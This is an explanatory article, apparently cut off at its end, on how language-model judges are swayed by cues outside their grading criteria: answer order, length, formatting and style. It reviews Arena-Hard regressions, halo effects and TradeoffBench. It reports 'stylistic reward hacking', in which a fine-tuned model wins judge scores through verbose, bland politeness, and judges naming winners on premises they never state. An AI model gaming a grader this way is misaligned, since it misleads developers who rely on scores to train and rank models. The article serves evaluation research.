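# Biases of language-model judges that act as unwritten grading criteria

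## How a language-model judge grades, and what counts as an unwritten criterion

A language-model judge is a large language model prompted to grade or compare answers, usually those of other language models. Developers use judges to rank models on benchmarks and to produce the reward signal for training new ones. The judge is given written instructions and criteria to apply, often called a rubric. Experiments since 2023 have shown that its verdicts also depend on features that no criterion covers, including the order of the answers, their length, their formatting, the citations or expert labels they carry, and whether the judge wrote one of them.

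### What a judge reads and returns

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the grading process as E ← P(x ⊕ C). Here x is the material under evaluation, C is the context (normally a prompt template that contains the guideline), ⊕ joins the two into one text, P is the language model, and E is the resulting score, choice, label or sentence. The model generates E as a continuation of the combined text, and nothing in this set-up separates the features that should count towards the grade from those that should not.

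Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg until the yolk is firm. The grading guideline has three criteria: the method must work, the answer must give a time, and a beginner must be able to follow it. A last line adds that length should not count. The first answer, in a single sentence, is to lower the egg into boiling water, leave it for ten minutes, then cool it under the tap. The second gives the same three steps as a numbered list under a bold heading. The judge receives the question, the guideline and both answers, and returns a verdict, usually with a short explanation. The two answers are nearly tied on the written criteria.

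Real guidelines are often no more precise than this one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a prompt for comparing two answers that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, with no weights. The prompt also includes an ignore instruction, which is an instruction to disregard a named cue, in this case length: "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." The paper's prompt for grading one answer at a time lists the same six qualities but has no ignore instruction.

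### Three grading formats

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This format suits close calls but scales badly, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. With 20 models, there are 190 pairs for every question.

In direct scoring, the judge grades one answer at a time by giving it a number on a scale, from 1 to 10 in the prompt just described. Zheng and colleagues warn that a judge may miss subtle differences between answers this way, and that absolute scores are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise results if the judge model changes.

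Pass-or-fail grading splits the guideline into separate criteria, and the judge decides for each one whether the answer satisfies it. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), which describes a training method for tasks without checkable answers, combines these decisions into a weighted average:

s = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each a is 1 if the answer satisfies the criterion and 0 if it does not, and each w is a weight fixed in advance. If the egg guideline assigns weight 3 to a working method, 2 to a time and 1 to ease of following, an answer that works and gives a time but would confuse a beginner scores 5/6. The criteria should be narrow. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark on which five judges grade every response, each criterion is unambiguous, tests exactly one aspect, and is scored independently of the others.

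A set-up can also combine grading formats. In one of those that *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compares, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on five criteria, then enters its overall verdict in a separate field. No formula ties the verdict to the scores, so the judge can score one answer higher and still pick the other as the winner.

### Why judges replaced human raters, and where their verdicts go

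Language models are used as judges mainly because human raters are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures count the words that a text shares with a reference text, so they work poorly for tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Soumik credits their benchmark with popularising the use of language-model judges.

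That benchmark is MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, split evenly across eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. The same paper introduced Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models without a language-model judge. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer. The site is now called Arena and still builds its public leaderboard from users' votes. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major lab uses it.

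Arena-Hard uses a language-model judge instead of the human votes that Chatbot Arena collects. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, filtered 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena down to 500 difficult ones. For each prompt, the judge compares a model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model and rates its preference on a five-point scale. Using a fixed baseline avoids comparing every pair of models, the number of which grows quadratically as models are added. The judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, so a model's ranking is based on 1,000 judgments. Li and colleagues put the price at $20 per model and list the cost of human voting on Chatbot Arena only as "very high". Researchers still use the benchmark's second version to test newly trained models, as in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026).

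Model training also uses judges' verdicts. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that received higher rewards. A program can check many answers in maths and coding. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that recent work on open-ended tasks has turned to guidelines whose criteria a judge assesses one by one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) writes the reward as a weighted sum of the criterion scores, much like the formula above.

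Labs had usually handled hard-to-check tasks with a reward model, which learns from preference data to output a score. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek dropped such reward models for V4 and had the model being trained do the judging itself, on data built around guidelines. A judge's bias matters more in training than in a benchmark, where it distorts a ranking, because training rewards the model for producing more of whatever feature sways the judge.

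### Two kinds of unwritten criterion

A cue is a feature of an answer or its presentation that can be changed without changing the substance. It becomes an unwritten criterion when it changes verdicts even though the guideline omits or expressly excludes it. Zheng and colleagues listed three such effects in 2023, when, by their account, nobody had studied judges systematically. Position bias is favouring an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Length bias, which they call verbosity bias, is favouring longer answers whose extra words add nothing. Self-preference, which they call self-enhancement bias, is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Two other such effects are formatting bias (a preference for headings, lists and bold text when the content is the same) and authority bias (a preference for citations or expert labels, whatever the content).

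Some cues lead a judge to go against the guideline. Suppose the guideline says that an egg recipe must give the cooking time and that length should not count. If the judge picks the longer of two recipes because it is longer, even though it leaves out the time, the verdict violates both instructions. Clearer wording might not have helped, since the guideline already settled which recipe should win.

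When a guideline leaves a decision open, the judge relies on other cues. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of a user who asks how to get to campus. The guideline has four pass-or-fail criteria: the answer names two travel options, mentions the cost, selects one option, and uses at most 12 words. One answer passes only the first two criteria, and the other passes only the last two. With weights of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are reversed, it loses by the same margin. The guideline contains no weights, so it doesn't determine a winner, and a judge that picks one has supplied its own trade-off. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion", a term that describes the unsupported decision and doesn't imply that the judge intended it.

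Single words can also leave a criterion unclear. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish ambiguity, where a term has several distinct meanings, from vagueness, where it has one meaning with unclear boundaries. They cite OpenAI's guideline for detecting political bias in ChatGPT, which relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". Careful definitions can remove the ambiguity, but the judge still has to decide borderline cases. If it decides whether "a beginner can follow it" by looking for a numbered list, numbered lists become part of what the criterion means. That verdict would be hard to call a breach of the guideline, even though nobody decided that numbered lists should count.

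Whether a judge has broken its instructions can be unclear. The MT-Bench prompt tells the judge to consider "level of detail" and to ignore length, but adding detail usually makes an answer longer. When the judge prefers the longer answer, readers will disagree about whether it broke the instruction on length or correctly applied the criterion on detail.

### When a preference is a bias

For the same reason, a judge that tends to pick longer answers does not yet have a length bias. A recipe that adds "start timing when the water is boiling again" is longer and also better. To separate the two explanations, Soumik built two sets of pairs. In 50 padded pairs, one answer is an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long, with elaboration but no new facts. In 25 cut pairs, one answer is thorough and the other is the same text chopped to roughly 40% of its length, so that the longer version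 really is more complete. Different habits of judging predict different results:

| What the judge responds to | Padded pairs | Cut pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | Picks the longer answer | Picks the longer answer |
| Quality | Declares a tie or picks the shorter answer | Picks the longer answer |
| Neither | Shows no preference | Picks at chance |

The padded pairs are needed to detect a length bias, because a judge that grades on quality and a judge that only counts words would choose the same answers in the cut pairs.

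Formatting is a harder case, because adding a bold heading and a numbered list to the egg recipe may make it easier to follow. If the guideline includes clarity, a judge that prefers the version with the list may be applying the guideline correctly.

### How experimenters isolate a cue

The basic test for a bias uses a controlled pair, two answers that differ, as far as possible, only in the cue under test. Position is easy to isolate. Soumik shows the judge the same answer twice, so any preference must come from the order. Zheng and colleagues instead had one model answer each question twice, which gives the judge two similar but distinct answers to choose between, though one may really be slightly better. Other cues are harder to isolate. Padding written by a language model may add a useful remark. Self-preference is harder still because, as Zheng and colleagues note, one cannot easily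 rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

In a position swap, the judge compares the same two answers twice, with their order reversed the second time. A judge that picks the same answer both times is responding to something in the text, while one that picks whichever answer comes first is responding to the order. Zheng and colleagues award a win only when the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and otherwise record a tie.

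Swapping the order of the answers matters when testing the other cues too. In Soumik's original formatting pairs, the formatted answer always came first, so a preference for the first answer would have looked like a preference for formatting. Averaging over mirrored pairs, which were added later, separates the two effects. The longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 padded pairs, and the original length figures were too high because the calculation confused position with length.

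When the construction of the test pairs cannot settle a case, the judge's choices can be compared with those of human raters. If people who see the same pairs choose the formatted answer as often as the judge does, the formatting may well make the text easier to read, but if the judge chooses it far more often, readability does not explain the gap well. Soumik ran this check with two annotators on only 30 pairs. Human raters can also respond to the same cues as the judge, so their choices may be an unreliable standard.

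To put a number on the result, Soumik uses a signed bias score:

b = P(prefers the answer with the cue) − P(prefers the answer without it)

In an invented example, a judge compares 50 pairs of answers with equal content, one formatted and the other plain. It picks the formatted answer 40 times, picks the plain one 4 times and declares 6 ties. Then b = 40/50 − 4/50 = 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the judge avoids the cue. Ties count in the denominator but favour neither side, so different results can give the same score. A judge that splits 43 to 7 with no ties also scores 0.72, and a score of zero can mean 50 ties or an even split of 25 to 25.

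The score measures bias only where a tie is the right verdict. A good judge should get a high b on the cut pairs, where one answer is better. Where the right verdict is in doubt, as with formatting, the human score on the same pairs is the baseline. If people split 28 to 12 with 10 ties, their b is 0.32, and human taste does not account for the remaining 0.40 of the judge's preference.

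## How much of the verdict five written criteria explain: the Arena-Hard experiments

Researchers can look for unwritten criteria by having the judge score an answer on every written criterion before giving an overall verdict, then checking whether the verdict follows from the scores. Benjamin Feuer led two studies that did this on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares each model with a fixed baseline. In 2024 his team reported that style scores predict the overall result almost perfectly. In 2025 they reported that, for some judges, all five criteria together explain hardly any of the verdict. The findings are compatible because the first describes averages over the whole benchmark and the second describes single verdicts.

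### Style and the overall score

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, replaced the benchmark's judging prompt with one that defines five criteria:

- Correctness: the facts are right and the answer follows the user's instructions.
- Completeness: the answer contains everything its audience needs to understand it.
- Safety: the answer deals only with the safe parts of a request.
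- Conciseness: there is no rambling or unnecessary detail.
- Style: the vocabulary and sentences are varied, the tone is friendly, and the answer avoids formulaic devices such as overlong lists, generic introductions and pat summaries.

The judge compares the two answers on each criterion, using a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and then gives an overall verdict on the same scale. The prompt instructs the judge not to favour longer answers or answers that resemble its own writing, but doesn't specify how to weight the criteria.

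Pooling the judgments over the benchmark gives each model six scores, one per criterion and one overall. Feuer and colleagues correlated each criterion's score with the overall score across models, for four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise together along a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score, mean of four judges | Standard deviation across judges |
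|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Completeness | 0.963 | 0.040 |
| Correctness | 0.881 | 0.079 |
| Safety | 0.727 | 0.147 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 | 0.128 |

Ranking the models by style alone gave exactly the same order as the overall ranking. Feuer and colleagues concluded that judges implicitly reweight the criteria they are given, favouring style and completeness.

Correlations between averages usually run higher than correlations between single judgments, because chance differences on individual questions cancel out, so this figure does not mean that the judge picked the better-styled answer 99.9% of the time. The models also differed greatly in ability. One was OPT-125m, a 2022 model with 125 million parameters, and a model that weak will do badly on almost any criterion, which pushes most of the correlations up. Conciseness is the exception. It hardly tracked the overall score,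 although the prompt gives it the same standing as the other criteria.

The ranking also put a model with 8 billion parameters first, above GPT-4. The model was a version of Meta's Llama 3, fine-tuned on a dataset called Magpie and then trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Feuer and colleagues attribute its high rank to verbose, didactic and blandly polite answers to every prompt, and call this "stylistic reward hacking". In a separate comparison, the preference training raised a Magpie model's Arena-Hard score from 18.0 to 40.8. Its average on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8, while instruction following rose by 1.9 points and safety by 5.0. The extra training therefore brought some measurable improvement, but far less than you would expect from the judge's score.

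In one sample, the top scorer responds to a question about building a chatbot that answers questions from CSV and PDF files. It opens with "What a fantastic idea!", gives a series of lists under five headings, and closes by wishing the user good luck. The written criterion was to mark down exactly these habits, yet the style ranking matched the overall ranking, so this model must have come first on style too. If the sample is typical, the judge was scoring style by something other than the definition in the prompt. The later section "Headings, lists and bold text" uses controlled pairs to examine whether headings and lists alone earn such marks.

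### Damaging the answers on purpose

A correlation doesn't show what causes the verdict, so Feuer and colleagues also ran an experiment. They made several versions of the Magpie model's answers, each version damaged in one way, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. For one version, the researchers changed a single salient fact in each answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote the other versions, under instructions to alter the style and keep the core meaning. The last column below applies each loss in score to a hypothetical starting score of 50.

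| Version | Change | Share of score lost | A score of 50 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | As few different words as possible | 8% | 46 |
| Wrong | One salient fact altered | 13% | 43.5 |
| Concise | As short as possible | 63% | 18.5 |
| Sarcastic | Rude, jeering tone throughout | 96% | 2 |

Feuer and colleagues argue that these priorities are backwards, because sarcasm is a minor failure of helpfulness and a false answer is a serious failure of honesty. The concise version's result is the hardest to reconcile with the prompt, which includes conciseness as a criterion and a note that short answers typically score higher on correctness.

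The comparison in the table is imperfect because some versions change the original answer much more than others. In the chatbot answer, the false version changes one bullet point, which now recommends formatting the extracted data inconsistently. The sarcastic version changes nearly every line and contains several dozen rude sentences, since its instructions were to try to annoy the reader. The bland version is so close to the original that its 8% loss may only reflect how little was changed. The concise version loses content as well as words. Its instructions were to remove helpful tips and code comments, and the sample no longer explains what each of the suggested PDF tools is for. A judge could fairly mark that down for completeness. The sarcastic version also deserved some penalty because it breaches the written request for a friendly tone.

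The 13% is also ambiguous because the judge may have noticed the false fact and given it little weight, or may have missed it. Arena-Hard's standard prompt has the judge write its own answer before correcting mistakes in the two candidates, while the modified prompt forbids the judge from writing one. Feuer and colleagues found that dropping the judge's own answer hardly changes how models rank, but rankings are a poor measure of whether a judge catches single errors. The correctness scores of the damaged answers would help distinguish between the two explanations.

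The experiment shows that a change of tone can remove almost the whole score while the facts stay nominally the same. It doesn't show how much tone affects the score compared with truth, which would require changes of matched size, such as one rude sentence against one false one.

### Schematic adherence, step by step

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined how a judge's criterion scores relate to its verdict within each comparison. Their measure, schematic adherence, is the degree to which a judge's overall verdicts can be reconstructed from its own criterion scores.

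For each comparison i, they record the five criterion scores f₁ to f₅ and the overall verdict o, all from 1 to 5. They then fit a linear formula:

oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + β₂fᵢ₂ + β₃fᵢ₃ + β₄fᵢ₄ + β₅fᵢ₅ + εᵢ

Each β is a weight, and ε is the difference between the actual verdict and the formula's prediction for that comparison. The fitting procedure estimates the weights from the data by minimizing the sum of the squares of these differences.

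A judge might follow a consistent rule that isn't a weighted sum. It might, for instance, care about style only when the answer is correct. So the researchers fit a second formula that adds the square of every score and the product of every pair of scores, which brings the number of coefficients to 21. The products capture interactions, where the effect of one criterion depends on another, and the squares let extreme scores count disproportionately. For each formula they compute

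R² = 1 − Σ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)²

where ô is the verdict the formula predicts and ō is the average verdict. An R² of 1 means that the scores determine the verdict completely, and 0 means that the formula does no better than guessing the average every time. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two values.

An invented example with two criteria and eight comparisons shows the arithmetic. Each combination of scores occurs twice, with a different verdict each time.

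| Correctness | Style | The two verdicts | Predicted verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 and 4 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 and 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 and 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 1.5 |

The best linear formula is o = −1.5 + 0.5 × correctness + 1.0 × style, so this judge gives style twice the weight of correctness. Every prediction misses by 0.5, and the eight squared misses add up to 2. The squared distances of the verdicts from their average of 3 add up to 12. So R² = 1 − 2/12 = 0.83, and 17% of the variance is unexplained. Adding a product term does not improve the fit, because the formula already predicts the average verdict of each row.

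The judges in the study were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two open-weight models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. The last two ran both with and without written reasoning before the verdict.

| Judge | R², linear | R², with squares and interactions | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 | 52% |
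| QwQ-32B, without | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 | 87–91% |

The more flexible formula adds at most four percentage points. If these judges combined the criteria by a hidden but consistent rule, squares and products cannot capture that rule.

Feuer and colleagues also compared the criteria with one another. In one of their main settings, the rank correlation between most pairs of criteria, averaged over the four judges, was above 0.93, so criteria with different definitions behaved almost interchangeably. This makes the regression's estimates of individual weights unreliable, even where R² is sound, because shifting weight between two criteria that nearly always move together barely changes the predictions.

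### How an Elo-style ranking hides the misses

Arena-Hard's leaderboard combines the single verdicts into a ranking with a method related to Elo, the rating system from chess. Each model gets a strength θ, and the probability that it beats the baseline is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_model − θ_baseline))

The procedure converts each five-point verdict into a win or a loss, counts a strong preference three times, and finds the final scores that best fit the results. When Feuer and colleagues repeated their regression on these scores, R² rose to 0.998 for the linear formula and 1.000 for the other formula. Their regression on single verdicts had left an average of about 55% of the variance unexplained.

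In the invented example, averaging the two verdicts in each row gives 4.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 1.5, exactly what the formula predicts. R² rises from 0.83 to 1, although the judge is no more consistent than before.

Whether this matters depends on what causes the misses. If they are random, averaging is the right way to remove them. But if the higher verdict in every row went to the longer answer, a model that always writes long answers would gain half a point in every comparison. The final ranking would include that advantage and still look stable.

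The near-perfect fit is also less impressive than it looks, because each set contained only 10 to 12 models. If the regression used one data point per model, a formula with 21 coefficients would reach an R² of 1.000 whatever the results were.

### What the unexplained share contains

In 2025 Feuer's team wrote that most of the variance in verdicts has "no known cause". Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) go further with the same figures in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*. They attribute the variance that the criteria leave unexplained to factors outside the guideline and call it "implicit bias". The regression does not support this attribution, because R² does not distinguish bias from random variation. In the eight invented comparisons, it is 0.83 whether the higher verdicts went to longer answers or fell at random.

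Several other things can lower R², including the prompt itself. The 2025 version includes an instruction to consider, before giving the verdict, how much each criterion should matter for the task. Suppose an answer scores 4 on correctness and 2 on style. A judge might sensibly give it a 4 overall if the task is debugging code and a 2 if the task is a poem. A single set of weights predicts the same verdict for both, so a judge that follows the instruction perfectly will look erratic. The researchers also define a version that fits separate weights to clusters of similar questions, but the headline figures come from one formula for all questions.

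Unreadable output can also weaken the fit. When the software failed to find a score in the judge's reply, it recorded "no preference". This happened in 0.06% of cases for GPT-4o-mini. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the average rate ranged from 8% to 40% depending on the setting, and from 13% to 21% in the settings without reasoning. Even these rates hardly account for an unexplained share near 90%.

A judge's verdict can also vary randomly on the same input. The 2026 follow-up ran each judge five times to measure this variation, but the R² figures it restates come from the 2025 analysis, which does not subtract it. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) does control for this randomness. It reverses the numbers on a grading scale, keeps the description of each level, and converts the resulting scores back. It counts disagreement with the original scores as an effect of the numbering only where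 that disagreement exceeds the disagreement between two identical runs of the same judge. A comparable baseline for schematic adherence would show how much of the 26% or the 90% could be something other than noise.

Evidence from another task suggests that noise can be fairly small. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, score 977 Brazilian exam essays three times each. Differences between repeated runs made up 7.8% of the variance in total scores. Sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, accounted for 38% to 100% of that, depending on the judge. But scoring an essay differs from comparing two chatbot answers, and a small model like DeepSeek-R1-32B may be far less consistent.

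The results are also limited to older judges. The 2026 follow-up reused the four judges from 2025, and nobody appears to have published this regression for a judge released in 2026. The share of the verdict that the criteria explained ranged from about a tenth to three quarters across the four, so the figures don't represent language-model judges in general.

### Style, or a general impression

The halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the scores for separate qualities, could also explain the 2024 correlations. A judge might find an answer impressive as a whole, score it highly for correctness, completeness and style alike, and pick it as the winner. The style score would then correlate almost perfectly with the verdict even though style had not caused it.

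Feuer and colleagues found some evidence for this in a factor analysis of 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables that could explain why a set of scores are correlated. Correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on one shared factor, with loadings (correlations with that factor) of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81. Safety and conciseness had loadings of only 0.10 and −0.10. A halo would produce the three high loadings, but so would real quality, since a good writer also tends to get facts right and cover the subject. The two low loadings are evidence against a halo strong enough to affect every criterion.

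The order of the criteria in the prompt may also matter. Style is the last of the five, so a judge that works through the list in order writes its style score immediately before the verdict. Because language models generate each part of a text from what precedes it, this closeness alone might strengthen the link between the style score and the verdict. Shuffling the criteria would test this.

Measuring a halo requires removing the correlation between criteria that real quality produces. Sunkavalli does this with a statistical model that predicts every score from estimates of the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. The halo is the average correlation between criteria in the differences between actual and predicted scores. On the Brazilian essays, it averaged 0.26 across the 12 judges, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49.

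Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that judges were at least as prone to the halo effect as trained human raters, but it set judges on one exam against people on another. When both scored the same English essays on the same criteria, the result reversed:

| Essay set | Judges, median | Judges, range | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

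Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved, because the measure depends heavily on how one calibrates the model. The same human raters scored between 0.00 and 0.26 on it when analysed without the judges. There is no good evidence here that only machines show a halo.

### Grading each criterion separately

If the scores contaminate one another because the judge produces them together, an obvious remedy is to ask for each in a separate call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) states the ideal formally. Let M(c, R)[r] be the verdict of judge M on criterion r when it grades conversation c against the set of criteria R. Then for any two sets R and R′ that contain r,

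M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

The judge's verdict on a criterion should not depend on which other criteria it is grading at the same time. When it does, the paper calls this rubric interference.

Separate calls reduce the halo. When Sunkavalli tried them on six of the cheaper judges, the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. The scores became more distinct from one another, but not necessarily more accurate.

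A study of newer judges gives reason to doubt that. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grade 5,003 answer-criterion pairs that humans had already graded, both one criterion at a time and with the whole guideline at once. They mainly wanted to compare these judges with cheaper classifier-like models, and their conclusions were the same either way. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the automated judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels in both modes. So separate calls did not remove the errors that the judges share, and they cost about 80% more for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

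In 2025, Feuer and colleagues tried grading correctness, conciseness and style separately on Arena-Hard. The scores changed dramatically but the ranking of models stayed largely the same, so they concluded that joint scoring had not caused the problems they found. The stable ranking is weak support for this, because their own analysis shows how much a ranking hides. The large change in scores suggests that grading the criteria together does affect the judge.

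A more drastic remedy is to calculate the overall verdict from the criterion scores with fixed weights, as pass-or-fail grading does, instead of asking the judge for it. Schematic adherence is then perfect by construction. But the remedy works only as well as the individual criteria do, because a cue that influenced their scores still affects the verdict, and a halo effect would raise several scores at once.

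Written criteria can work very well when they leave little to interpret. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports on exam grading with a detailed guideline that contains the official answer. The choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variance in scores, and the judges showed no length bias or preference for models of their own family. Without the guideline, scores rose and the judges' scores diverged. Most of the benefit came from the official answer, which Arena-Hard's open-ended prompts do not have.

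## How judges decide when the guideline leaves the winner open

Without an official answer to grade against, two answers can each win on different criteria. The Arena-Hard judges reweighted criteria in general, but in a conflict like this the winner depends only on the weights. In Pan and colleagues' question about getting to campus, one answer passes only the first two criteria, the other passes only the last two, and the guideline gives no weights.

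### When a guideline supports a winner

Pan and colleagues count a winner as supported only if every weighting that the guideline permits favours the same answer. For each criterion, let x be +1 if answer A does better, −1 if answer B does better, and 0 if they are level. The weights w add up to 1. A's lead is then

L = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The guideline supports A if L is above zero for every permitted set of weights, B if L is below zero for every permitted set, and neither otherwise. In the campus example, L = w₁ + w₂ − w₃ − w₄, which is +0.40 under one of the two weightings given earlier and −0.40 under the other. The guideline permits both weightings, so it supports neither A nor B.

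If a guideline lists its criteria without weights, and each criterion must count for something, an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none (the strict Pareto rule).

Guideline authors can settle more cases by setting bounds on the weights, without fixing exact values. Suppose there are four criteria and each weight must lie between 0.20 and 0.40. An answer that wins on three criteria and loses on one leads by at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so the guideline supports it. An answer that wins on two, draws on one and loses on one may have no lead (0.20 + 0.20 − 0.40 = 0), so that case stays open. Bounds can also protect a particular criterion. If safety may weigh up to 0.55, an answer that wins on everything except safety could trail by 0.10, so the guideline no longer supports it. Bounds can't express some priorities, such as a veto under which a dangerous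 answer always loses, so these need a separate rule.

When the guideline leaves the winner open, a judge needs an added premise to pick one, such as "cost matters more than brevity". In silent value completion, the judge adds this premise without stating it.

### Forbidden winners on TradeoffBench

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, TradeoffBench, to test whether judges decline to pick a winner when the guideline doesn't determine one. It has 700 small tasks, such as deciding which of 66 and 11 is larger, with four generated answers to each, which gives six pairs per task and 4,200 in all. A program can check all five criteria: the result is correct, two supporting facts are present, the layout is right, the answer stays under a word limit, and it contains a required word. In one pair, both answers correctly choose 66, but the first exceeds the word limit and the second omits a supporting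 fact. That pair is one of 1,345 conflicts. In another 2,566 pairs, one answer wins under the Pareto rule, and in the other 289 the answers tie on all five criteria.

In the main test, the judge receives only the five results (first better, second better or same) and the Pareto rule, with an explicit ban on inferred weights, priorities and majority voting. When the results conflict, the only correct output is "underdetermined". Because the judge never sees the answers, misreading them can't explain why it names a winner.

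Six open-weight judges took this test without written reasoning. All six were right on every pair without a conflict. On the conflicts, they picked forbidden winners at very different rates:

| Judge | Conflicts with a forbidden winner | Conflicts with the same forbidden winner after a position swap |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.8% | 0 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 102 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 62 |
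| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 165 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 72 |
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 176 |

All 577 choices counted in the last column went to the answer that won on more criteria, although the prompt had banned this majority rule. The other forbidden choices changed with the order of the answers. In 766 of the conflicts, GLM-4-9B picked whichever answer came first. Mistral-Small-24B picked a winner only when the answer that won on more criteria also came first.

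In 518 of the conflicts, the criteria split evenly, as in the campus example. No judge picked the same answer in both orders in these conflicts. Four of the judges sometimes named a winner, and it was always the answer shown first. So these judges tended to count criteria when the count favored one answer, and any choice they made in a tie depended on position.

When a judge counts how many criteria each answer meets, its verdict depends on how the guideline was divided into criteria. Suppose a guideline for hard-boiled egg recipes has one criterion for a method that works and three for presentation: a heading, numbered steps and fewer than 60 words. Nobody chose to give presentation three times the weight of a working method, but a judge that counts will prefer a tidy recipe that leaves the yolk runny over a working recipe that meets none of the presentation criteria.

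Ordinary prompts don't forbid judges from filling gaps in the guideline. Pan and colleagues also showed the six judges the full answers and asked which was better overall, with a tie allowed. They used 849 conflicts where the winner would stay open even if correctness counted at least as much as completeness, and completeness at least as much as the other criteria. The judges named a winner in 97% to 100% of them.

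### What reasoning fixes

Judges that receive exact criterion results almost never make a forbidden choice if they reason in writing before the verdict. Pan and colleagues ran three judges on all 243 possible combinations of five results, in both orders, in three notations and with three random seeds. Without reasoning, the judges' choices depended heavily on the notation. Qwen3-8B picked a forbidden winner in 79% of conflict prompts when the results were a list of words, and in 8% when they were a table with one row per criterion. With reasoning, the three judges picked a forbidden winner in only two of 9,720 conflict prompts, once after overlooking an entry and once after noting a four-to-one conflict but still giving the majority's choice.

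Real text is harder to judge because the judge must first decide which response is better on each criterion. In a test of 200 conflicts, each presented in both orders, Qwen3-8B with reasoning broke the explicit rule in 84 of 400 prompts, the newer Qwen3.8-27B in 31, and GPT-6.1-sol, a hosted OpenAI model, in none.

The result for GPT-6.1-sol changed when Pan and colleagues removed the rule. They asked it to compare the answers on each criterion and then give an overall assessment. It could explain itself, and it could still answer "underdetermined". It named a winner in 176 of the 400 prompts, each time after reporting a conflict between the criteria itself. How often it did so depended on how lopsided the conflict was:

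| Criteria won by each answer | Prompts | Winner named |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 148 | 5% |
| 2 against 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 2 against 1 | 156 | 66% |
| 3 against 2 | 6 | 83% |
| 3 against 1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4 against 1 | 24 | 96% |

Whenever one answer had won on more criteria, GPT-6.1-sol chose it, so it was using the same majority rule as the weaker judges, though here nothing forbade it. The problem is that in 119 of the 400 prompts (29.8%), its output stated no premise that would justify the choice. It stated such a premise in 52 prompts, usually that one answer met more criteria, and five were ambiguous. The prompt allowed an explanation but didn't require one, so the 29.8% measures how often this judge fails to volunteer a premise. Requiring one might lower the figure. The tasks are also synthetic, so the rate on everyday questions could be quite different.

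### Pairs that people have scored

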